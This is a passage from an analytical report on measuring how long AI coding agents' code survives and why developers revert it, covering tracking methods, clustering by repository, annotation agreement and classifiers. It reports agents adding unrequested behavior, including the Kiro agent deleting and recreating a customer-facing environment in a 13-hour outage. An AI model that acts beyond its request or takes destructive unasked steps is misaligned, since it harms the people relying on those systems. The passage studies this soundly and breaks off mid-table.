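For each group they ran 44 analyses. Half compared agents' lines with people's across all repositories, and half compared them only within the same repository. The 22 analyses in each half used different combinations of methods for following lines, choosing files, counting code and defining a change. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio was below 1, they recorded that agents' lines lasted longer. If it was all above 1, they recorded that developers changed agents' lines sooner, and otherwise they recorded no difference.

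### Following a line by number or by identity

In the earlier example, the library's due-date line moved from line 40 to line 52. A program that tracks lines by number checks line 40, finds different text and records a change that nobody made. A program that tracks lines by identity searches for the same text and finds it at line 52, or in another file if someone moved it there.

Rahman and colleagues ran both kinds of program on the same 276,314 lines. The HRs here compare lines across all repositories.

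| Who wrote the lines | Changed, by line number | Changed, by identity | HR, by line number | HR, by identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised agents | 46.8% | 18.3% | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Devin | 63.8% | 34.9% | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| People | 64.5% | 29.0% | | |

Most of the extra changes found by line number never happened. One of the researchers read the later history of 299 lines and labelled the changes without seeing what the programs had recorded. By those labels, 98.7% of the changes found by identity were real, compared with 35.9% of those found by line number. The false changes affected people's lines more than Devin's, which lowered Devin's hazard ratio from 1.29 to 0.99, though neither differs significantly from 1. The check covered only files with short histories, so both programs are probably less accurate on files that change often.

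Following lines by identity also misses about 7% of real changes. Most of the missed lines were identical to another line in the same file, as closing brackets often are, and Git can match a line to the wrong copy.

Gurov measured the effect of such errors over a longer history, in the 32.5 million lines of his 120 TypeScript projects. If every line that disappears from its place counts as deleted, half of all lines are gone within 1.3 years. His program searched each project for the deleted lines, including edited versions of them. It found that 8.3 million had survived, 6.5 million in edited form and 1.8 million in another file, compared with 11.0 million real deletions. When he followed lines through their edits, half were gone within 3.0 years.

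That gap is partly a matter of definition. The studies of agents' code deliberately treat a line's first edit as its end, so they would be right to count the 6.5 million edits as endings. Counting the 1.8 million moves would be an error, adding about one false ending for every ten real ones. Two thirds of the moves happened in 0.6% of the commits, so one reorganization of a project's files could badly distort its figures.

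Gurov's own program has the opposite problem and misses some deletions. It sometimes pairs a deleted line with an unrelated new one, or fails to follow a file that has disappeared. Based on manual checks, he estimates that it detects about 73% of real deletions (64% to 80%), so the 3.0-year estimate is probably too long.

He also found a timing error in his analysis. For about a fifth of the lines in one sample, he had kept counting a line as undeleted for an average of 1,081 days after someone rewrote it. This made longer lines look increasingly safe from deletion as they aged. After he corrected the error, their advantage shrank with age and was no longer significant after a year. His figures show how large these errors can be, but he did not compare agents with people, so it is unclear which group the errors would favor.

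### Which files to include and how to count them

*Will It Survive?* left third-party and tool-generated files out of its main results. Without those files, developers had changed 25.0% of people's lines, and both groups of agents had a hazard ratio of about 0.9, neither significantly different from 1. With the files included, developers had changed 46.5% of people's lines but only about 21% of agents', and both hazard ratios were about 0.38. Of the third-party and generated lines that the researchers identified from the usual folder and file names, 96% came from people's PRs, and most of those lines were in a single bundled file.

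Researchers also have to choose whether to count lines or PRs. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 lines to the library's code in one PR, and nobody touches them. In nine other PRs it adds ten lines each, and developers rewrite all of those lines. About 8% of the agent's lines were changed, but so were 90% of its PRs. Both figures are correct, but the line figure is low mainly because most of the lines came from one large PR.

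Devin's hazard ratio depends on how its code is counted, because developers changed a much smaller share of the lines in its largest PRs than in the rest. The largest, to a project called pdfme, holds over 40% of Devin's lines, and developers changed only 4.8% of the lines in it. They changed 5.5% of the lines in Devin's five largest PRs, compared with 37.5% in the other 407. The hazard ratio is 0.90 if every line counts equally and 1.19 if every PR does. It is 1.56 if the unit is a block, meaning a run of consecutive added lines that counts as changed once any of its lines is changed. Only the figure for blocks is statistically significant.

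Block length doesn't explain the result, even though longer blocks are more likely to be changed. Compared with human-written blocks of similar length, Devin's had hazard ratios of 1.39 for single lines, 1.74 for two to ten lines and 1.44 for longer blocks.

Some researchers save computing time by sampling, for example by following at most 20 files per PR and 100 lines per file. This drops many of the lines in the largest PRs and raises Devin's hazard ratio (HR) from 0.90 to 1.29. The human-supervised agents' lines are spread more evenly across PRs, and their HR stayed below 1 whether the researchers counted lines (0.89), PRs (0.72) or blocks (0.83).

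### What counts as a change

Rahman and colleagues counted any edit to a line, but also tried a stricter rule that counts an edit only if it alters the structure of the surrounding function. In a library's loan software, for example, changing the loan period from 21 days to 28 wouldn't count, but adding a condition that gives children longer loans would.

Whether a study counts restyled lines as changed affects Devin's results most, because projects often restyle its code. In the project lingo.dev, one commit changed 128 of Devin's lines to pass an automatic style check, but only 17 of those changes were structural. Among changed lines that the researchers could classify, 14.2% of Devin's had no structural change, compared with 7.0% for the human-supervised agents and 5.8% for people.

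Switching rules never reversed a result. The conclusion was the same in 19 of the 24 analyses that the researchers could run under both rules. The other five all concerned human-supervised agents, and in four of them a difference became significant under the stricter rule. For example, the hazard ratio for these agents within repositories went from 0.81, which was not significant, to 0.72 (0.48 to 0.92).

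The stricter rule, which counts only changes to the code's structure, is less useful for finding faults. It misses repairs that correct a single wrong number, even when they fix a serious bug.

### Comparing across or within repositories

The two groups of agents worked in largely different repositories. Code by human-supervised agents appears in 150 of the 215 repositories and Devin's in 31, but only ten have both. The repositories with Devin's code have a median of nine contributors, compared with four in the rest. A comparison of the two groups across all repositories therefore partly reflects differences between the projects.

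When every line counts equally, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 across all 215 repositories and 0.62 across the 31 that also have people's code. It is 1.06 when the researchers compare lines only within each of those 31 repositories. This comparison avoids mixing busy projects with quiet ones, but its confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 2.08, so developers could be changing Devin's lines anywhere from 59% less often than people's to about twice as often.

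With so few shared repositories, the researchers could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's HR were below 0.32 or above 3.13. Finding no difference within repositories therefore rules out only very large differences.

Individual projects can have opposite results. In the weave project, developers changed 17% of the lines written by human-supervised agents and 93% of those written by people. In mini-qr, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of people's, though the agents had added only 30 lines.

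### How one bulk edit creates a false difference

Lines in the same repository often change together, because one decision can affect hundreds of them. Suppose ten libraries each have 100 lines written by an agent and 100 written by people. Over six months, developers in nine of the libraries change five lines of each kind. In the tenth, developers also change five of the lines written by people, but they remove the loan download feature and delete the file that contains all 100 of the agent's lines.

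Altogether, 145 of the agents' 1,000 lines have changed (14.5%), compared with 50 of people's (5%), a difference of 9.5 percentage points. If a researcher treats all 2,000 lines as independent, the standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.145 \times 0.855}{1000} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval is then 6.9 to 12.1 points, which seems to leave no doubt that agents' lines change sooner.

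But the difference is zero in nine libraries and 95 points in the tenth. Treating each library as one observation gives the same 9.5-point average, with a standard error of 9.5 points. The interval now runs from about −12 to 31, so the data are consistent with no difference. If the tenth library had deleted a file of people's code instead, people's lines would have looked worse by the same amount. Comparing within repositories doesn't solve this, because every library in the example already has lines from both groups.

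Researchers can account for lines in the same repository changing together by clustering the standard errors by repository. In the comparison of Devin's lines with people's across repositories, clustering raises the standard error of the log hazard ratio from 0.008 to 0.38 and widens the hazard ratio's confidence interval from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent observations, the roughly 466,000 lines in this comparison contain about as much information as 200 independent ones.

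Gurov also mistakenly treated lines as independent in earlier versions of his work. Lines committed at night then seemed to face a different risk of deletion (p < $10^{-100}$), but after he clustered by repository, the p-value was 0.22. Of the 15 line features he tested, such as length and position in the code, nine that had looked significant no longer did.

The table shows how clustering changed the 88 results. Each cell gives the number of analyses in which agents' lines lasted longer than people's, the number that showed no difference, and the number in which agents' lines changed sooner, in that order.

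| Comparison | Lines independent | Clustered by PR | Clustered by repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, across repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 0 / 13 / 9 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 20 / 1 | 0 / 22 / 0 |
| Human-supervised, across repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Human-supervised, within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 12 / 9 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |

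A researcher who treated lines as independent could have reached any of the three conclusions about Devin. Clustering by PR removes only some of the false differences, because a single bulk edit can remove lines from two PRs in the same repository. With clustering by repository, Devin's code changed sooner in only three analyses, all of which counted blocks.

Rahman and colleagues also checked how many significant results chance alone would produce by shuffling the agent and human labels among the PRs 500 times and rerunning the analyses each time. For Devin's code across repositories, about 35% of the shuffles produced three or more "sooner" results with clustered errors. Even the 15 such results found with independent errors could be due to chance, since 8.6% of the shuffles produced 15 or more.

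### How long to follow the code

Requiring eight months of follow-up instead of five removes the 142 most recently merged Devin PRs, which contain 61.7% of Devin's lines. This raises Devin's hazard ratio across repositories from 0.90 to 1.70 and the number of "sooner" results from three to eight, even with standard errors clustered by repository.

To find out why the hazard ratio changed with longer follow-up, the researchers dropped the same 142 PRs but followed the rest for only five months. The hazard ratio was 1.72, so the change came from dropping those PRs, not from the extra three months. Dropping the pdfme PR alone gives 1.42, so that PR accounts for much of the change. Within repositories, the difference was not significant at any of the longer follow-up periods.

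Choosing a period after looking at the data is even riskier. The survival curves suggested that developers changed Devin's lines sooner in the first week, and within repositories the hazard ratio for that week was 1.72 (p = 0.007). The researchers then split the 31 repositories at random into two halves, using one half to choose the early window and the other to test it. They did this five times, and the effect never appeared in the half used for testing.

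### Code by human-supervised agents

For human-supervised agents, the direction of the result hardly depended on the method. Of the 44 estimates, 42 were below 1, meaning that agents' lines lasted longer than people's, and 24 of those were significant with errors clustered by repository. The only significant result in the other direction came from counting blocks and following lines by number, the method that was wrong about most of the changes it recorded. Shuffling the labels, either across or within repositories, rarely produced as many "longer" results (p = 0.008 for both).

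Copilot accounts for most of this. Its HR within repositories was 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95), while the intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1. *Will It Survive?* also found a significant advantage for Codex, but Rahman and colleagues weighted every PR equally there and clustered errors by PR. The newer analysis weights every line equally and clusters errors by repository. Its HR for Codex is 0.83 (0.47 to 1.22), which is below 1 but too uncertain to count as an advantage.

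The 44 analyses all use the same PRs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If something other than code quality makes these agents' lines last longer, it could affect every analysis. One possible cause is that these agents' PRs were merged later, which none of the 88 analyses adjusts for. Copilot's lines probably do last longer in these projects, but it is unclear whether Copilot is the reason.

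### Five published designs on the same data

Rahman and colleagues then applied the designs of five other studies to the lines in their own dataset. These replications are approximate because the original studies used different data and follow-up periods, and two also measured different outcomes.

| Original study | Published result | Result on these data | Effect of changing one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
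| Xia and Miller | No overall difference (HR 1.11), but more corrective changes (HR 1.49) | No overall difference (HR 0.92) | Corrective HR is 0.68 or 1.37, depending on how commits are classified |
| Popescu and colleagues | People's commits keep all their lines more often than any agent's | True of Claude Code, Devin and Cursor, but not of Codex or Copilot | Within repositories, only Copilot differs, and its lines last longer |
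| Kraishan | Churn is lowest for Claude Code, below people's for Copilot and Cursor, and level for Codex and Devin | Slightly below people's for Codex and Copilot, slightly above for the rest | Adjusting for repository, no agent differs |
| Sawada and colleagues | People make about 83% of later commits to agents' files | People make 88.2% | The share varies with the unit and follow-up period |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agents' PRs have 1.62 times the odds of a verified fix | Agents' PRs have 0.86 times the odds of any change | Not comparable |

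The researchers conclude that a single choice in each design changes its headline result, but only two rows of the table clearly support this. The differences between agents that Popescu and Kraishan reported mostly disappear when agents and people are compared within the same repositories. In Xia and Miller's design, neither corrective hazard ratio differs significantly from 1, so the rerun shows that the classifier affects the result but not that 1.49 is wrong. Sawada and colleagues' finding holds up.

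The last row is weak evidence about verified fixes, because the rerun counted any change to a PR's lines, including new features. Its result also depended on which repositories were included. Across all repositories, developers changed lines from 51.7% of Devin's PRs within 30 days, compared with 46.0% of people's. In the 31 repositories with PRs from both, the percentage was higher for people's PRs.

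### A checklist for future studies

Rahman and colleagues turned their findings into ten recommendations:

1. Follow lines by identity, confirm each change in the commit's diff, and repeat the analysis with a second method.
2. Remove third-party and generated files, and don't sample lines within a PR. Report results by line and by PR, and the share of lines that come from the largest PRs.
3. Report edits, deleted lines, deleted files and whitespace changes separately, and check the result with a rule that counts only structural changes.
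4. Test the method for classifying commits against labels that people have assigned.
5. Compare agents with people in the same repositories. Report how many repositories contributed and the smallest difference the data could detect.
6. Cluster standard errors by repository, and compare the results with those from shuffled labels.
7. State how long the code was followed and which PRs that leaves out, then try a longer period.
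8. When asking who maintains agents' code, state the unit, the follow-up period and the rule for recognizing an agent.
9. Check whether the HR changes as lines age. If it does, report it for separate periods, and test any period chosen after seeing the data on repositories held back for that purpose.
10. Publish the results of all the reasonable combinations of choices, not just one.

For Devin's survival results, the second, fifth, sixth and seventh mattered most, since each could change the estimate or the verdict by itself.

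Gurov checked 22 published studies of how long lines and other pieces of code last. Only nine explained fully how they followed code through renames and moves, and none clustered its standard errors. Xia and Miller do cluster by repository, so their wide interval for the overall hazard ratio is more realistic than the narrow intervals that come from treating lines as independent.

The checklist doesn't cover PR merge dates, so a study could follow all ten recommendations and still compare agents' code from June with people's code from April.

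## Deciding why a change was reverted

Reverts, fixes and line survival show that developers undid or changed an agent's code, but not why. To find out why, a person or a language model has to examine each change and label the cause, such as unrequested behavior, an omission, a defect, or something unrelated to the code.

### The evidence an annotator can use

A reverted PR can leave up to six kinds of evidence.

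| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Revert message | Which commit the developer undid, and sometimes the symptom or the reason | The reason, if the developer kept Git's default text |
| Linked issue | What went wrong for users or, if it came before the change, what the developer asked for | Which lines caused the problem |
| Review discussion | Whether a reviewer noticed the behavior and accepted it | Everything about PRs that nobody discussed |
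| Test results | Whether something failed, and whether it started failing after the merge | Which part of the change failed, and any fault that no test covers |
| The two diffs | What the change did, and how much of it the revert undid | Why the developer undid it |
| Original request | Whether the developer asked for the behavior | Whether that behavior led to the revert |

Git's default revert message doesn't include a reason, so finding one depends largely on what the developer adds. Shimagaki and colleagues, whose study of six projects predates coding agents, could assign a reason to only 47% of about 3,100 reverting commits. The share was 79% and 76% in two Sony Mobile projects, one of which had a process for documenting reverts, but 27% and 33% in two Android releases.

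Reading code review records as well as commit messages let researchers classify another 133 reverts, 124 of them in Android. Review records don't always help, though. In one Android review, a developer wrote, "I can't remember what the original reason for the revert was".

The researchers also asked 30 developers of one Sony project why changes had been reverted. Twenty replied, covering 81 reverts, and their answers matched the researchers' labels for 71. Some of the other ten answers were more specific than the information in the repository. The researchers had used the label "requirement change" both when one developer adapted the code to a redesign of other components and when another removed a feature that the company had dropped.

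### Why the request matters

Suppose the library's loans page gets each book's details from a separate catalogue server. If the server has no record of a book, it returns null, a value meaning "nothing", and the page crashes. A developer asks an agent to add a null check, a line or two of code that checks whether the value is null before using it.

The agent adds the check. It also shortens the timeout, the time the page waits for the server before giving up, from 30 seconds to five. After the merge, the library tries the change on staging, a private copy of the website. The catalogue server there takes about eight seconds to answer, so the loans page fails to load. The developer reverts the whole PR with the message "Revert null check, breaks staging".

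An annotator who has only the message and the test results would probably label the change a defect because it broke something. But whether a change is a defect or unrequested behavior depends on what was requested, so the same diff can get different labels.

| What the developer asked for | Label for the shorter timeout |
|---|---|
| "Add a null check for books with no catalogue record" | Unrequested behavior |
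| "Stop the loans page crashing or hanging when the catalogue misbehaves" | Defect, because a shorter wait was a reasonable part of the task but five seconds was too short |
| "Add a null check and cut the timeout to five seconds" | Neither, because the agent did as the developer asked and the request was the mistake |

An annotator could also reasonably choose both labels. In the everyday sense of a defect as any fault in the code, the five-second timeout is both unrequested and defective. The PR could also contain two separate faults. If the null check hid every loan whenever one book had no record, the part the developer asked for would have a defect, and the timeout would still be unrequested. A study can avoid forcing a choice by asking whether the developer requested each behavior and whether it worked.

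Annotators often can't answer the first question from public data, because the prompt is usually missing. The PR description is a poor substitute because agents often write it themselves. A line such as "Also reduces the catalogue timeout" shows what the agent did but not whether anyone wanted it. If the developer assigned the task through an issue, the annotator can read the request, but the developer may have added instructions elsewhere. The project may also have a guidance file with a rule that no call may wait longer than five seconds, in which case the agent was following a standing instruction.

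An annotator can sometimes decide why a change was reverted without seeing the prompt. Hardly any request for a download button would include renewing people's loans, so the button in the first section is almost certainly unrequested behavior. The timeout is harder to classify because many sensible requests would include it. Annotators who work without prompts will therefore identify strange additions more reliably than plausible ones.

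Takerngsaksiri and colleagues gave their annotators the text and diffs of each pair of PRs, but not the prompts. That was enough to judge whether a later PR repaired an earlier one. To tell whether the repair fixed a defect, an omission or unrequested behavior, the annotators would also have needed the prompts.

### Which part of the PR was at fault

The library's revert removes the null check and restores the 30-second timeout. A researcher who treats every reverted line as faulty would blame the null check as well as the timeout change, although the null check worked. The one-line message makes this mistake more likely because it mentions only the null check.

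The reliable way to find the faulty part is to try each part alone.

| Null check | Timeout | Result on staging |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 5 seconds | Page fails to load |
| Added | 30 seconds | Page works |
| Not added | 5 seconds | Page fails to load |
| Not added | 30 seconds | Page works, except for books with no record |

These results suggest that the timeout caused the failure. If the page had failed only with both parts in place, the cause would be how they interact. If it had failed in all four rows, the cause would be something outside the PR, perhaps another change that the library deployed at the same time, and the developer would have reverted sound code.

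Running these tests for a study would mean rebuilding each project's staging system as it was at the time, which is rarely practical. The developer may not have run them either, since undoing the whole change is faster than finding the cause. One Android developer reverted a patch "to give us more time to investigate", so they didn't yet know the cause when they wrote the message.

Later commits can provide some of the missing evidence. If the null check returns in a new PR that leaves the timeout unchanged, the developer evidently had no objection to the null check. If it never returns, she may have rejected it or not got around to it. A partial revert is more informative from the start. If she had only set the timeout back to 30 seconds, the diff would show which part she objected to.

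### Reverts that have nothing to do with code quality

The loan download button could be reverted even if it works perfectly. The library might take it out on Friday because a new version of the website is due that day and the help page isn't ready. The library might have merged the button before a PR that the button depends on, in which case a developer would revert the button, merge the other PR and reapply the button. Two developers might each have asked an agent for the same feature, so one copy has to be removed. The library might also have decided to buy a different loan system.

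Developers also revert sound changes temporarily, for example to see whether a crash stops without them, and then reland them (merge them again). When a PR is reverted because it was merged before another PR it depends on, the cause is easy to mistake for a defect. The revert message may contain only "breaks the build", and the code does break the build until the other PR is merged.

Shimagaki and colleagues found many reverts of this kind among human-written commits. They sorted the reasons into 13 categories, including moving a commit to a different branch, an unneeded feature, a better solution, and the end of a temporary workaround. At Sony Mobile, workarounds for problems in other companies' code accounted for 17% to 31% of reverted commits. Developers had planned to remove these workarounds once the other company delivered its own fix.

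Duplicate work is not one of the 13 categories. It may be more common with agents, because starting a second attempt takes little effort. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that agents' fix PRs most often stay unmerged because tests fail or another PR has already resolved the issue. Some duplicates presumably pass review and are later reverted.

Shimagaki and colleagues also divided the reasons into internal ones, such as the author's mistakes, and external ones, such as changes in other companies' code. External reasons made up 80% and 86% of the classified reverts in the two Sony projects, while internal reasons made up 71% and 72% in the two Android releases. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to Sony's dependence on code from Google and the chipmaker Qualcomm. The share of reverts caused by bad code therefore depends heavily on the project, regardless of who wrote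 the code.

The Android figures are also very uncertain. In the earlier release, the researchers classified 266 of 970 reverts. The internal share would be 19% if all the others had external reasons and 92% if they all had internal reasons. Developers may be more likely to explain a revert when something has visibly broken, which would make the 71% too high.

The split between internal and external reasons also doesn't separate bad code from good code. The internal group includes bugs that the team found itself, as well as commits that developers reverted because of a wrong bug number or a branching decision. The researchers put bugs that users reported in the external group. A comparison with agents' reverts would therefore have to start from the 13 individual reasons.

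Even then, there is no human baseline for unrequested behavior, because none of the 13 reasons covers it. The closest is "introducing bugs", which includes both commits with harmful side effects and commits that failed a later test. The library's timeout would also be classified as "introducing bugs", regardless of what the developer had asked for.

The time before a revert gives a hint of its reason. The table shows the median number of days for some of the reasons.

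| Reason for the revert | Sony X | Sony Y | Android L | Android M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code didn't compile | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Introduced a bug | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Users reported a problem | 83 | 37 | 32 | 22 |
| Temporary workaround ended | 43 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| Feature no longer needed | 41 | 50 | 1 | 28 |
| Solution no longer valid | 82 | 35 | 67 | 28 |

Developers usually found and reverted their own mistakes within a week. A study that follows PRs for a week will mostly find faults, while one that follows them for 90 days will also find many dropped features and workarounds that were no longer needed. Timing can't show why a particular change was reverted, though. Reverts prompted by users' reports happened about as late as those for changed plans, and in Android L the median dropped feature lasted only a day.

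### Measuring agreement with kappa

Researchers have no definitive record of why a change was reverted, so they check their labels by having two annotators label the same cases independently. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which the annotators agree. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, two people judged whether the second PR in each of 50 pairs fixed the first, and they agreed on 45 pairs (90%).

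Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If both annotators answered "not a fix" most of the time without reading anything, they would still agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own label counts but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

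Calculating $p_e$ requires knowing how often each annotator used each label. Both annotators confirmed a fix for 14 merges, so suppose they agreed on 14 fixes and 31 non-fixes, and that of the five disputed pairs, one annotator labeled two as fixes and the other labeled the remaining three as fixes.

| | Second annotator: fix | Second annotator: not a fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: fix | 14 | 2 | 16 |
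| First annotator: not a fix | 3 | 31 | 34 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

By chance, both would choose "fix" in $\frac{16}{50} \times \frac{17}{50}$, or 10.9%, of pairs, and both would choose "not a fix" in $\frac{34}{50} \times \frac{33}{50}$, or 44.9%. Together that is 55.8%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.900 - 0.558}{1 - 0.558} \approx 0.77$$

This matches the kappa that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report. The annotators achieved about 77% of the possible agreement beyond chance. The estimate is rough because there are only 50 pairs, and its 95% interval is about 0.6 to 0.95.

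The same 45 agreements would give a much lower kappa if one label were rare. If the annotators had agreed on one fix and 44 non-fixes, with the same five disputes, chance agreement would be 87% and kappa only 0.23. They would agree on 90% of the pairs, but on only one of the six that either of them labeled a fix. The same problem arises when a cause of reverts is rare, so a study of a rare cause should report kappa or the agreement on that label, not just the overall percentage.

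Rare labels are also easy to overcount. Say 10 of 200 reverts were due to unrequested behavior. An annotator who catches eight of them and wrongly gives that label to 5% of the other 190 will count about 18, nearly twice the true number, and more than half of those labels will be wrong.

Agreement also falls when the labels become finer. The annotators in the study labeled each change as a direct fix, a related change or an unrelated one. Their kappa was 0.60 on these three labels, compared with 0.77 on whether the change was a fix or not. The language-model judge's agreement with a person was similar to that between two people on the two-way label, at 0.78, but only 0.46 on three labels. The researchers therefore based their main results on the two-way label. Separating defects from unrequested behavior is another fine distinction, and the annotators didn't have the request it depends on,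 so there is little reason to expect better agreement on it.

### Keyword rules and language models

Rahman and colleagues tested labeling methods on a larger scale. They classified the 5,303 commits that first changed a line in their dataset as corrective (fixing a defect), adaptive (adding or adapting features), perfective (improving what exists) or preventive (avoiding future problems). They did this separately with keyword rules and each of three language models, then compared the results with one researcher's hand labels for 618 commits.

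The keyword rules agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.38. The individual models scored 0.69 to 0.71, and combinations of their answers scored 0.71 to 0.72. Two people who labeled the same 100 commits agreed at 0.68, so the models matched the human labels about as well as a second person did. Showing the models only the commit message, without the diff, made almost no difference to their agreement.

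The rules failed mainly because they labeled a commit corrective whenever its message contained a word like "fix". The message of the commit that restyled Devin's lines in lingo.dev begins with "fix:", so the rules labeled it corrective, but two of the three models labeled it perfective. The three models together contradicted the rules in this way on 584 commits, and in the opposite way on 57. Xia and Miller's classifier, which also starts with rules, scored 0.94, so better rules are possible.

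Keyword rules can also misclassify agents' commits in a way that rarely affects people's. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues found that rules matching parts of words picked up the security keyword "auth" in the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add. With this error, 29.7% of the changes to agents' code counted as preventive, compared with 18.8% for people's code. Most of that gap disappeared when the rules matched only whole words.

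The models make similar mistakes. They agreed with each other at 0.84, more than any of them agreed with people. When all three gave the same answer, it matched the human label 86% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right in only 54% of cases. These split cases are about one in six commits, and they are the ones a person most needs to check.

The choice of classifier changed several conclusions.

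| Question | Keyword rules | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers change Devin's code for different reasons than people's code? | Yes (p < 0.001) | No (p ≥ 0.37) |
| When an agent makes a later change to anyone's code, is it more often to fix a defect than when a person does? | Yes, 46.9% compared with 33.4% | No, less often |
| How fast do corrective changes reach agents' lines, using Xia and Miller's design? | HR 0.68 | HR 1.37 |

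One hazard ratio in the last row is above 1 and the other is below, but neither differs significantly from 1. After Rahman and colleagues corrected the models' labels for known errors, about 24% of changes were corrective for both agents' and people's code. On this evidence, developers fix defects in agents' code about as often as in people's.

A hand-labeled sample can mislead too. Among the hand-labeled commits, 28.1% of changes to code written by human-supervised agents were corrective, compared with 21.1% of changes to code written by people (p = 0.038). The models' labels showed a similar gap in those commits but none in the 4,155 others from these two groups, so the researchers treat the gap as an artifact of the sample.

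These labels all describe the purpose of a later commit. Annotators would classify both fixing a defect and removing an unrequested timeout as corrective, so a kappa of 0.7 on these labels doesn't mean that a model could tell the two apart.

### Blame for Amazon's retail outages

Companies have evidence that public repositories lack, such as incident reviews and engineers' own accounts, but the cause of a failure can still be disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times and CNBC, reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* repeats reports that an outage on 2 March lost about 120,000 orders and another on 5 March lost 6.3 million.

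The press accounts rest on an internal document for a meeting about the outages. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes a Financial Times report that the document described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with AI-assisted changes among the factors. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the document, and someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes from the second before the meeting.

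Amazon disputes this account. It said in a public statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls this a user error and blames its own systems for letting the error spread further than it should have.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The document covered incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement covers a single week. "AI-assisted changes" is also broader than "AI-written code", since it includes changes an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice. The deletion could have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing admission. Amazon makes AI coding tools, so it has a reason to prefer the first explanation.

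Even the one incident that Amazon describes has several possible causes: the outdated wiki, the tool's advice, the engineer's decision and the missing safeguard. Fixing any one of them might have prevented or limited the outage, so choosing one as "the cause" is partly a choice about who should change their behavior. A person wrote the change, so a study that identifies agents' work by commit markers would count it as human-written.

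The accounts also differ on what Amazon did next. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026). The Safety Mag describes a 90-day period in which engineers working on the affected systems need extra approvals for critical changes. Amazon's denial and The Safety Mag's account could both be true, because Amazon denied only that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools.

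An earlier outage at Amazon's cloud division looks more like unrequested behavior. The Financial Times, as Orosz quotes it, reported that in December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Orosz argues that the engineer is responsible for not limiting what the agent could do. That may be right, but it doesn't settle whether anyone asked for the deletion. Few people would ask an agent to delete a running system, so the deletion was probably unrequested, but the published account doesn't include the engineers' instructions to Kiro.

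## How often the cause was unrequested behavior

Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, read 500 reverting commits from agents' PRs and sorted them by reason. Their study is the most direct evidence on how often agents' code is undone because it did something nobody wanted, since Kraishan and Gupta counted reverts but did not examine their causes.

### Five hundred reverting commits

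The researchers began with 33,580 PRs by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, containing 86,315 commits. About 890 of the PRs (2.66%) included at least one revert. The researchers sorted the 500 commits into eight categories and 25 narrower themes. The table shows the four largest categories.

| Reason for the revert | Share | Commits, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended side effects and overengineering | 22.33% | 111 |
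| Functional incorrectness | 22.13% | 110 |
| Code quality | 17.71% | 88 |
| Dependency management | 12.47% | 62 |
| The other four categories together | 25.35% | 126 |

The counts in the last column are inferred from the percentages, using a total of 497 commits. All four percentages fit that total, but none fits 500, which would make every share a multiple of 0.2%. The last row also assumes that each commit has only one reason.

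On these counts, the category of side effects and overengineering leads functional incorrectness by a single commit. Each category's share has a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points from sampling alone, so side effects and overengineering could account for 19% to 26% of such reverts. The margin on the difference between the two shares is about 6 points, so another sample of the same size could easily put functional incorrectness first.

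The sample may also reflect one agent more than the others. Oukay and colleagues found a reverting commit in 7.6% of Copilot's PRs and 0.7% of Codex's. At those rates, AIDev's popular subset would include about 380 Copilot PRs and 150 Codex PRs with a reverting commit. Copilot would then account for about 42% of the PRs with a revert but only 15% of all PRs. If the researchers drew their 500 commits in proportion, the reasons they found describe Copilot's work far better than Codex's.

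### How much of it was unrequested

The largest category combines two causes, neither of which exactly matches unrequested behavior. Suppose a library asks an agent to make the loans page load faster. The agent stores a copy of each member's loans for an hour, so a member who returns a book still sees it on the list. The outdated list is an unintended side effect, but it counts as a defect because the agent did the requested job badly. If the agent had also started storing copies of search results, that would be unrequested behavior, because the request covered only the loans page.

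Overengineering, too, is only sometimes unrequested behavior. For the download button, the agent might add nine file formats besides the spreadsheet, which would be unrequested behavior. Or it might produce only the spreadsheet but use six classes where one short function would do. That code is harder to maintain, but it does only what the developer asked for.

Other categories can also include unrequested behavior. An agent might cause a "dependency management" revert by upgrading a library without being asked, but it might also cause one by installing the wrong version of a library the task needs. A reviewer could object to an unneeded function on code quality grounds. The next table adds the categories one at a time, counting every commit in each as unrequested behavior.

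| Categories counted in full | Commits | Share of reverts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Side effects and overengineering | 111 | 22% |
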